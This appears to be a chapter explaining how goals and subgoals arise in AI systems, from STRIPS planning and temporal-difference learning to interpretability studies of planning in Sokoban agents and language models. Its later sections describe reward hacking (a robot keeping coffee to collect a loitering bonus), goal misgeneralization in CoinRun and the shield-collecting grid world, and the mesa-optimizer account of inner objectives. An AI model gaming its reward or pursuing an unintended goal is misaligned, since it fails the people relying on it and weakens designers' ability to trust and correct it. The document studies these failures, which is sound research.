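In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program, the General Problem Solver, that works from a goal. Its main method, means-ends analysis, goes roughly as follows:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and find a difference.
2. Choose an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If some precondition of the action doesn't hold yet, make that precondition a new goal and start again from step 1.

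Subgoals arise at step 3. The programmers supply the possible actions and a table showing which differences each one reduces, but they don't list the subgoals for a particular problem.

Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute used the same idea in STRIPS, a planner for a mobile robot called Shakey. STRIPS describes a state of the world as a collection of facts. Each action has a set of preconditions, a list of facts it adds and a list of facts it deletes. Any fact on neither list stays the same. This convention makes descriptions much shorter, because nobody has to state that driving down a corridor leaves Sam's wish for coffee unchanged.

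The delivery robot's actions fit this format. Suppose the robot can move either way around a ring of four places, in the order coffee shop, office, laboratory and mail room.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move (either direction) | Robot is at a neighbouring place | Robot is at the new place | Robot is at the old place |
| Pick up coffee | Robot is at the coffee shop and has no coffee | Robot has coffee | Robot has no coffee |
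| Deliver coffee | Robot is at the office and has coffee | Sam wants no coffee; robot has no coffee | Sam wants coffee; robot has coffee |
| Pick up mail | Robot is at the mail room and mail is waiting | Robot has mail; no mail is waiting | Robot has no mail; mail is waiting |
| Deliver mail | Robot is at the office and has mail | Robot has no mail | Robot has mail |

Let the robot start in the laboratory without coffee, and let the goal be that Sam wants no coffee. The difference between the present state and the goal is that Sam does want coffee, and "deliver coffee" is the only action that removes it. That action requires the robot to have coffee and to be at the office. The robot has no coffee, so having coffee becomes a subgoal. "Pick up coffee" would achieve it, but only at the coffee shop, so being at the coffee shop becomes a subgoal too. The coffee shop is two moves from the laboratory.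 Once the robot has its coffee there, the remaining precondition is to be at the office, one move back. The finished plan, with the reason for each step, is:

```
1. move to the office        (it is on the way to the coffee shop)
2. move to the coffee shop   (step 3 needs the robot there)
3. pick up coffee            (step 5 needs the coffee)
4. move to the office        (step 5 needs the robot there)
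5. deliver coffee            (this makes the goal true)
```

The order in which a program works on the subgoals matters. If it starts with being at the office, it achieves that subgoal in one move, then undoes it by leaving for the coffee shop and has to achieve it again. Here, this only adds some computation. In harder problems, such interference between subgoals caused early planners to produce clumsy plans or none at all, and a lot of later planning research dealt with this problem.

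More than sixty years ago, programs could already derive subgoals like "have coffee" without learning anything. So deriving subgoals doesn't, by itself, separate learning systems from conventional ones.

A planner's subgoals are also easy to trace and remove. The robot goes to the coffee shop in step 2 so that it can carry out step 3, which enables step 5, which makes the goal condition true. The subgoals depend entirely on that condition, so if the operator deletes it, the next plan will not include the trip.

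Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are another family of hand-written programs with goals. The name comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning, in which an intention is a desire that a person has committed to. In the software, beliefs are stored facts about the world, desires are outcomes the program could pursue, and intentions are the desires it has started to act on. Programmers write a library of plans, each with an event that triggers it, a condition for using it, and a list of steps. A step can be a subgoal that calls another plan. The program repeatedly takes in new events, finds the plans that fit, selects among them, carries out the next step of an intention, and drops any intention that has succeeded or become impossible.

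A BDI version of the delivery robot would respond to Sam's order by adopting a coffee-fetching plan. If mail arrived on the way, the robot could add it to its options and continue fetching the coffee, whereas a program that replanned from scratch at every event might keep switching between the two tasks. If the coffee shop had closed, the robot would drop the plan and look for another in its plan library, perhaps one that uses a vending machine. Programmers wrote the subgoals in those plans, and the running program only selects which plan to use and when. The basic design does not include learning or looking ahead.

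The psychological names can mislead, because many BDI systems do not represent the goal explicitly. The coffee plan has a trigger and some steps, but the program may contain no condition such as "Sam wants no coffee" that it could test. A planner that nobody describes in terms of desire can therefore represent its goal more explicitly than a program with a component called "desires".

### Correct plans that nobody foresaw

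A plan can surprise an operator even when the operator can read the planner's goal. Suppose Sam has mail waiting, the robot is in the laboratory, and the operator wants Sam to have his mail. The operator types the condition "no mail is waiting" as the goal. The shortest plan is to move to the mail room and pick up the mail. The plan ends there because the condition is now true, so the robot stays in the mail room with Sam's mail instead of delivering it.

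The search was correct, because picking up the mail does delete the fact that mail is waiting. The operator typed a condition about the mail room, although the requirement was about Sam. If the operator adds "the robot has no mail" to the goal, the planner extends the plan so that the robot takes the letters back past the laboratory to the office and delivers them. Trained systems can also exploit a badly stated objective. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a learner that does so as simply doing what its designers specified.

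With so few actions, the operator would spot the problem as soon as the plan appeared, but nobody could check in advance every plan a larger system might produce. Even six actions allow 7,776 sequences of five steps and more than 60 million of ten, although the preconditions rule most of them out. People use search to avoid going through the possibilities themselves, and some of the results are welcome surprises, such as the proof about isosceles triangles that impressed Good.

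The action table can also be wrong about the world, because it contains the planner's domain assumptions, the W of the scheme, written inside the program. The entry for "deliver coffee" is correct only if Sam is in his office. If he has gone home, the robot will carry out a valid plan, leave the cup on his desk and update its state to show that Sam wants no coffee. This is the same kind of failure as a false assumption about landing gear, except that here the assumption is an entry that an engineer can look up and correct.

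Engineers can reduce surprising behavior by restricting the actions available to a program. The delivery robot will never wedge the mail-room door open or order coffee by telephone, because its table of actions has no entry for either. A longer table would make the robot more useful but would also allow more plans that its engineers hadn't anticipated.

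## How learning systems form intermediate goals

The planning robot derives its subgoals from a table of actions that a programmer wrote. Learning systems can form intermediate goals without such a table. Some store only a number for each situation, while others write their subgoals in English.

These systems also differ in whether they store a subgoal or recompute it. The planning robot recomputes its subgoals from the goal condition each time it plans, so they do not outlast that condition. A system that stores a subgoal may keep pursuing it after the reason for it is gone.

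### A doorway that acquires a value

Suppose a single doorway connects two rooms, each divided into cells, and an agent starts somewhere in the first room. When it reaches a particular cell three steps beyond the doorway, it receives a reward of 1, the trip ends, and the agent starts again. It receives no reward for any other step.

The agent learns a value function, which estimates how much discounted reward will follow from each cell. It could wait until the end of a trip and then average the returns, as Monte Carlo control does. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate after every step instead:

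V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the cell the agent has just left, s′ is the cell it has entered, r is the reward for that step and γ is the discount factor. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate for s and a slightly better-informed one that combines r with the estimate for s′. The step size α sets how much of that difference each update removes.

Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, every value starts at 0, and every trip goes straight through the doorway. On the first trip, no value changes until the last step, which brings the reward and raises the value of the cell just before the reward to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second trip, the cell before that one gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because it now leads to a cell with a value above 0. The doorway gains value on the third trip.

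| Trip | One step before the doorway | Doorway | One step beyond | Two steps beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| After long training | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The doorway's value settles at 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward comes on the third step from there. The cells one, two and three steps before it settle at 0.729, 0.656 and 0.590. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value will therefore move towards the doorway from anywhere in the first room. This agent has to know which cell each move leads to, but many programs avoid that requirement by learning a value for each action in each cell, with a very similar update. The repair station in the monster game becomes attractive in the same way, because it leads to better-scoring situations.

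Nobody specified the doorway as a goal, in the reward or anywhere else. The agent's behaviour is directed at it by Nagel's two marks, since the agent gets there from many starting points and resumes its course after a push. But nothing in the system represents "get to the doorway". The doorway's number is one in a series that keeps rising in the second room, and the doorway matters only because every route to the reward passes through it. On Okasha's stricter account, which requires an inner state that represents the outcome, the doorway would probably not count as a goal.

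An engineer can easily check that this number guides the agent by printing the table of values, or by setting the doorway's entry to 0 and watching the agent turn back just short of the doorway.

If someone removes the reward and stops training, the learned values stay the same and the agent still goes to the doorway, its intermediate goal. In Dickinson's terms, this is a habit. Even if training continues, the doorway keeps its value for a while. If an engineer makes the agent repeat the same trip without the reward, the value of the last cell halves on the first trip, but the doorway's value stays at 0.81 for two trips and falls to about 0.71 on the third.

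Larger systems face too many situations to list in a table, so they store their estimates in the weights of a neural network. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent in which one network produces both a policy and a value estimate. The more the return exceeds the estimate, the more training strengthens the action taken. The value estimate helps train the policy but does not choose actions, so an engineer could delete it after training without changing the agent's behavior. A detour to a doorway would be part of the policy and would not appear in a printed list of values.

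### Subgoals that a program stores explicitly

In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the options framework, which lets a learning system treat a course of action as a single choice. An option consists of the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. For example, the option "go to the doorway" could start anywhere in a room, follow a policy that heads for the doorway, and stop there.

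The agent learns values for such choices with almost the same update as before. If an option takes k steps, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γᵏV(s′) − V(s)]

where R is the discounted reward collected on the way and s′ is the cell where the option stops. From three steps before the doorway, the option is worth 0.9³ × 0.81 = 0.590, the same as walking there cell by cell. But the doorway's value now reaches that cell in a single update instead of creeping back one cell per trip.

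The stopping condition is an explicit subgoal, which an engineer can print and read. If the engineer also wrote it, the option resembles a plan in a BDI agent's library. A program can also find the subgoal itself by looking for bottlenecks, places that many routes share. It might record trips between randomly chosen cells and count how many pass through each cell. Very few pass through a corner, but every trip from one room to the other passes through the doorway. The cells right beside the doorway also have high counts, so the program needs some rule for picking one of them. It can then train an option's policy by giving the agent a bonus for reaching the chosen cell.

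This subgoal comes from the layout of the rooms, not from the reward. If the engineers move the reward to another part of the second room, the option is still useful, but many values in the table have to change. The program stores the option but can learn to stop choosing it. The engineers wrote the rule that bottlenecks make good subgoals, but they never specified the doorway itself.

Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, wanted a more general account of how an agent with no goals at first could develop some. They define a goal as a set of world states that an agent desires to achieve through its own action, where differences within the set don't matter. On this definition, "get more reward" is not strictly a goal, because it names no particular result that would count as success. They propose that goals are abstractions from rewards, and give a method for extracting them.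 It rewrites the reward as a distance:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e₁(c) + e₂(a)

In this formula, c is the context, a is the action, h(c) is the goal for that context, and f(a) is the outcome of the action. The last two terms account for whatever depends on the context alone or the action alone. For a robot arm reaching for a ball, h would give the ball's position and f the hand's position. In one experiment, Rolf and Asada used a reward based only on how visually striking things were, and the system still developed representations of an object to reach for and of its own hand.

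They also prove that any reward or value function can take this form. For a finite table of rewards, we can see why by expanding the square, which gives −‖h‖² + 2h·f − ‖f‖². The terms e₁ and e₂ can cancel the two squared terms, leaving 2h·f. With enough components in h and f, such products can reproduce any table of numbers.

This generality makes the method widely usable but weakens the result as evidence about goals. If every reward function has goals hidden in it, extracting one does not show that the system uses it to choose actions. Rolf and Asada's system also needs a reward before it can form any goals. In *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence*, Corbacho (2019) proposes agents that build "goal schemas" as they need them, but his formal definition of an agent already includes a set of internal drives.

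### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained neural networks to play the game using these rewards: 10 for completing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step. None of the rewards was for planning. The networks were also "model-free", meaning the engineers built in neither a description of what each move does nor a procedure for searching through moves.

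The most successful design was a recurrent network, which carries a numerical memory from each step to the next. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, and the best-known version updates it three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, this agent solved 99% of the test levels. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, as if it were using the time to plan.

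All of this evidence comes from behaviour, which is the kind of evidence Guez and colleagues preferred on principle. They questioned whether we should deny that a network is planning if it has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. If the aim is to predict what an agent will do, perhaps we should count it as planning. But their results didn't show whether the network formed plans internally or had learned many rules of thumb.

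Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the memory of a similar agent. They first decided what a plan would contain. For each square, it might record the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square, or "never" if it won't, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.

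To look for this information, they trained linear probes. A linear probe is a small formula that multiplies a network's internal numbers by weights and adds them up to score each possible answer. Their simplest probe took the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a single square and scored five answers: up, down, left, right and never. With only 160 weights, it could hardly compute a Sokoban plan itself. As a check, they also trained similar probes on the board alone, and these did much worse.

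The decoded directions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some levels the agent replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. The probes also predicted later moves more accurately after the agent had stood still for five steps, which suggests it improved its plan during those steps.

Still, a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues changed the memory to see how the agent's behavior changed. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the memory along the short route, and the pattern for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment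 with patterns from untrained probes.

| What the intervention redirects | Patterns from | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | Trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's path | Trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's path | Untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied a lot between probes, so the box result in layer 1 is the least convincing, but the gap is large elsewhere. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, which is much better evidence than the probes or the behaviour alone.

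Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then tested directly whether such an agent remembers its plan. They could read the plan from particular channels of its memory without using probes. A channel holds one number for each square, and a high number in a "right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. When they erased the values these channels had carried over from the previous step and made the network recompute them from the board, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%.

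The network has 59 of these path channels and 37 others. Erasing the other 37 reduced the solve rate by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the amount of memory erased does not fully explain the damage. The agent depends on a plan that it builds over several steps and cannot fully rebuild in the time before a single move. It also keeps revising the plan, so its subgoals are partly remembered and partly recomputed.

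Some of the stored steps look very much like intermediate goals. When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions, the network stores the second push in a long-term channel until the first is over, then transfers it to a short-term channel. The second push is only a means of getting a box onto its target, and no programmer specified it for that level.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found weights that extend a path one square at a time in the channel's direction. The network has in effect learned part of the action table that a programmer would write for a planner like STRIPS. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards could solve a 40-by-40 level.

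The doorway's 0.81 reflects how soon the reward comes, but the numbers in the path channels do not. The network tends to choose a shorter path because its two ends meet first, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

This way of playing can appear fairly early in training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of extra thinking time emerged within the first 70 million steps. Bush and colleagues found that an agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well, which is consistent with the plans producing the benefit.

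Sokoban suits this research because a memory with one place for each square makes a network's plan unusually easy to find. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, and in a Sokoban network with no memory between moves, which must therefore recompute any plan it forms at every move. They leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

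### Words that a language model chooses in advance

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produce one new token at a time. Most are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. A mechanism called attention lets the layers also use numbers computed for earlier tokens. A model could therefore form a representation of a word it will write later and use that representation when processing the tokens in between.

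Pretraining does not explicitly reward choosing words in advance, because the training score depends only on predicting the next token. But a line that ends in a sensible rhyme is easier to write if the ending is already chosen. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such advance choices in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

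The researchers had expected the model to choose "rabbit" when it reached the end of the second line. To check, they built a more readable approximation of the model from units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break in the original model, which moved towards "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, a line about moonlight "Illuminating the peaceful night" became one about a meadow's "verdant green". In the carrot couplet, the intervention had an effect only at the line break,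 so the model had evidently stored its choice there and used it while writing the next line.

The result shows that a language model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but not how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or their tools had missed the features. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

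Research in 2026 suggests that this kind of planning varies a lot between models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a particular later word or concept and also shapes the words before it. In their simplest test, a model continues a sentence about someone who handles financial records. If the model is going to write "accountant", it should first write "an" and not "a".

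The smallest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen tested always chose "a" over "an". The largest whose features they examined, with 14 billion weights, usually chose "an" when the following word required it. Switching off the features for that word made the models worse at choosing "an". The models were much worse at planning couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-weight model used a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the model had settled on a sound without really building the line towards it.

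Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a model may not use information that a probe can read from it. They tested models of many sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the model's activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B adopted the new rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). The other models hardly responded, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Ma and Rui could change those models' rhymes only by intervening at the last word of the first line.

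So most of these models seem to recompute the rhyme as they write, by looking back at the word they have to rhyme with. Only Gemma-3-27B clearly depended on a choice stored at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two smaller models: steering the rhyme at the line break worked in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model relies on a stored choice. Using probes alone would have been misleading, because they would have indicated stored plans that many of these models barely use.

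Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why pretraining might produce so little planning. During pretraining, the model always continues from the correct text. If it favours "a" where the text has "an", the next prediction still starts from "an", so the mistake does not affect what follows. In reinforcement learning, a model usually has to continue from its own output, and a bad early choice can spoil everything after it. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this explanation, but it fits Butlin's emphasis on learning from consequences. If it is right, models trained by reward on long tasks should form more subgoals than we would expect from the rhyme experiments.

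### Subgoals in long tasks

An agent that spends an hour repairing a program must track many more steps than a model writing a couplet. Agents do much of this tracking in plain text. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents in which one language model writes subgoals for another policy to carry out, and others in which a single model's written reasoning serves as the plan. One system also keeps a task ledger, a lasting record of the task that it can consult when revising its plan.

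Suppose an agent repairing a program writes "first reproduce the error". The subgoal is now stored as a sentence, and the agent remembers it as long as the sentence remains in the model's input. An operator can read the sentence and test whether it matters by deleting or changing it and letting the agent continue. If the agent drops the step, it was relying on the sentence, but if it still reproduces the error, it has probably inferred the subgoal again from the task.

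The test is necessary because a model's written account of its internal workings can be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and then how it got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Inside the network, one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. A subgoal that a model writes in advance is more likely to affect what follows than an explanation it gives afterwards, but it might still have little influence.

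The evidence for subgoals inside the network is weaker for long tasks than for rhymes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B moving through grid worlds, some of which required it to reach an intermediate goal first. The model succeeded in these too, although irrelevant objects that looked like goals could bias its route. Probes could find the positions of the agent and the goal in the model's internal numbers, along with plans for several moves ahead, before it wrote out its reasoning. Afterwards, those numbers related mainly to the next action.

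One plausible explanation is that the model had come to store its plan in the written reasoning. But replacing parts of the model's internal state did not reliably change what it did, so the experiment does not show that the plans found by the probes controlled its behaviour. Ma and Rui's results make that a serious gap. The model clearly pursued intermediate goals, but it is still uncertain where those goals were located.

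*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) examines the same problem in programming. Its examples include merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts each half and merges the results. One question is whether the model represents "merge the two halves" before it begins writing that part of the code. An idealised agent would adopt this subgoal, keep it active while working on it, and move on when it was done. According to the paper, a transformer can't carry a state in this way over a long stretch of text because it runs out of layers.

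The limit exists because a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but higher layers can pass information back down only through the text. A state that the model revised at every token would therefore have to move up at least one layer each time, so a model with 60 layers could revise it at most about 60 times. Even a short program can take hundreds of tokens to write. A planned rhyme mostly avoids this problem because the model can form it once at the line break and look back at it while writing the few words that follow.

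In principle, a model could consult a fixed subgoal in the same way much later in the text. But if the subgoal has to change, the model must either write down the changes or infer its current subgoal again from the text so far. An operator who deletes a subgoal from an agent's ledger therefore cannot assume that the agent will stop pursuing it, because the task description and the half-finished work may be enough for the model to form it again.

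## When a learned goal differs from the specified objective

The doorway, the planned pushes in Sokoban and the rhyme words all helped a system do what its designers wanted. But a system can also do something they didn't intend, and the fix depends on the cause. The program may contain a mistake, the designers may have stated the objective badly, or training may have produced a different goal even though the objective was right.

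### Bugs, exploited rewards and wrong goals

Jackson's specification for the lift tells the program to stop the motor when the sensor at the requested floor comes on. Suppose the buttons number the floors from 1, but the programmer numbered the sensors from 0. A passenger who presses 3 then rides to the fourth floor. This program violates its specification, and an engineer who compares the two can correct the line at fault. (The Warsaw accident was different, because the A320's software did what its specification required.)

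The trained delivery robot can go wrong without any such bug. Suppose the engineers give it a reward of 1 when Sam gets his coffee, which ends the trip. To speed up learning, they add a bonus of 0.2 for every step the robot spends beside his desk. Once the robot is there with the cup, it can hand it over for a reward of 1, or keep it and stay. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying earns 0.2 + 0.18 + 0.162 and so on, a total of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2. If training works well, the robot will learn to stay beside the desk and keep the coffee, because that earns more reward than delivering it.

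Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as poor performance on the true reward that results from optimising an imperfect stand-in. The paper calls a stand-in "unhackable" if raising the expected return on it can never lower the expected true return. The robot's reward is hackable because switching from delivering to loitering raises the return from 1 to 2 while reducing Sam's coffees from one to none.

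The test is very demanding. If the engineers cut the bonus to 0.05, loitering is worth only 0.5 and the best policy is to deliver. But a clumsy robot that delivers the cup on three trips in ten and drops it on the way to the desk on the others earns 0.3 on average. A robot that always loiters earns more and delivers nothing, so the reward is still hackable.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct and the code that applies it has no bug. The trained system performs well until conditions change, and then it competently pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish this from reward hacking in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A system that exploits a bad reward scores highly on that reward, while a system with the wrong goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. An engineer who keeps calculating the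 reward after training can therefore often tell the two problems apart.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, and the best known uses a video game called CoinRun. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, next to a wall, but in the test levels the researchers put it in a random place the agent could reach.

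The trained agent generally ignored the displaced coin and continued to the end of the level. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, so the result concerns its goal and not just its skill. If it had fallen into the first pit, observers could not have told whether it was heading for the coin or the end of the level.

The researchers then trained more agents with the same reward, varying the percentage of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. At just 2%, the agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often. Higher percentages reduced these failures further.

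Invented numbers can illustrate why so few levels could matter. If the coin is always at the end, going to the coin and going right both score 10 on every level, so training favours neither policy. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels, and an agent that just goes right bumps into it in half of those, that agent averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9. Going to the coin still averages 10, so it has a small but consistent advantage of 1%.

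A few exceptions in training do not always correct the learned goal. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer guaranteed cheese.

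### Why the right reward can teach the wrong goal

Training selects a policy by its score on the training cases. Shah, Varma and colleagues observe in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that two settings of a network's weights can both score well on those cases and still behave differently elsewhere. The score then doesn't determine which setting training produces. That depends on what the network can easily learn with the training method used, and partly on chance, such as the random initial weights.

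In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. "Go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" would have earned the same reward in training. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to get there. The reward didn't favour colour over shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network or the way it was trained.

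Langosco and colleagues expect a substitute goal to be easier to learn than the intended one, because it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. In CoinRun, an agent that always goes right does not have to recognise the coin. In Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest, but only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying.

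The reward function in CoinRun gives the correct number for every level, including those with a displaced coin, so rewriting it would not change what the agent learns. To fix the problem, engineers have to change the levels or the way the network learns, which makes it useful in practice to distinguish this failure from a badly stated objective. A sceptic could argue that the training levels are also part of how designers specify the objective, and that those levels did not indicate that the coin mattered and the end of the level did not. This objection has some merit, and Langosco and colleagues themselves describe the relation between situations and reward in CoinRun as underspecified.

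### Collecting shields after the monsters have gone

In a grid world from Shah and colleagues, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward. When a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone.

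The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" led to much the same behaviour in training. In the longer tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Another agent was trained on 100-step episodes, so its training included time after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

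This agent first collected shields as an intermediate goal and kept collecting them after it no longer had a reason to, much as the agent in the two rooms kept going to the doorway after someone removed the reward. Here, though, the reward never changed, and the agent no longer needed the shields because of its own success.

The 25-step agent ate some apples in training and was never rewarded for collecting a shield, so the information it needed to learn the intended goal was available. But a policy that valued shields too highly still scored well enough. The agent collected somewhat fewer shields than it would have if it had always preferred them to apples, so it had learned a goal between the intended one and always preferring shields.

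Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization if the system could achieve the intended goal in the new conditions but its behaviour fits a different goal. They say that the system need not represent that goal internally or have any desire to pursue it. Their result therefore shows what the agent's behaviour was directed at, but not whether any part of the network represented "get shields".

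Language models can fail in a similar way, even without a reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks the user for the values of two unknown variables in an expression and then evaluates it. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?". In every example, the computer had asked a question before answering, and the model did the same even though 6 + 2 has no unknown variables.

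These demonstrations are small and several years old, and later researchers have looked for remedies other than making rewarded training more varied. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued to learn on the test levels without any information about rewards there. It reportedly went on to pursue the coin. That is encouraging, since unrewarded experience is often easier to obtain than rewarded experience. But this test was easier than Langosco's in one respect, because Langosco's agents had no chance to learn from the changed levels. An agent can learn from unrewarded experience that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but something else has to make it favour the one the designers meant.

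### Does a trained system search for its goal?

The experiments do not show what training puts inside the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described one possibility before there were any demonstrations, which is that the network is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The planning delivery robot is an optimizer, since it searches through sequences of actions for one that meets its goal condition.

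Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could turn a neural network into an optimizer, because searching through possible options might help it with its task. They call such a network a "mesa-optimizer" and the standard it uses to judge those options its "mesa-objective", or inner objective. Training finds an inner objective that produces good results on the training cases, and no programmer writes it. After training, the network's actions depend on that objective and no longer on the reward.

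For example, suppose an agent learns to get through mazes in which every door is red, and is rewarded for reaching a door. Its inner objective might be to reach a door or to reach something red, and either would earn full reward in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent whose objective is to reach something red would use its maze-solving skill to get to the furniture.

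Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who pursue other goals and sometimes decide not to have children. They don't expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny, and they say that the conditions under which training produces an optimizer are very poorly understood. Their paper establishes that an inner objective is possible but doesn't show that any particular network has one.

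In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner points out that a reward changes a network's weights so that whatever processing came before it becomes more likely in similar situations. On this reading, training builds habits of thought and action, and the finished agent need not care about reward at all. Turner limits his claim to certain training methods, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Langosco and colleagues used for their game-playing agents.

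Reward is often described as the agent's goal. Williams and Yampolskiy, for instance, state that the designer's goal is to create a useful agent, whereas "the agent's goal is to maximize reward". *Two notions of a goal* helps to clarify such claims by distinguishing a measure of success, which guides learning, from a target state, which guides action. Reward is the measure of success, but it need not be the target state. In a system that stops learning when it goes into use, only the target state still guides what it does.

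Neither Hubinger's reading nor Turner's implies that a trained system will automatically seek reward. They differ over whether it instead has a single objective that an internal search serves or a collection of habits that different situations trigger. One network might contain some of each.

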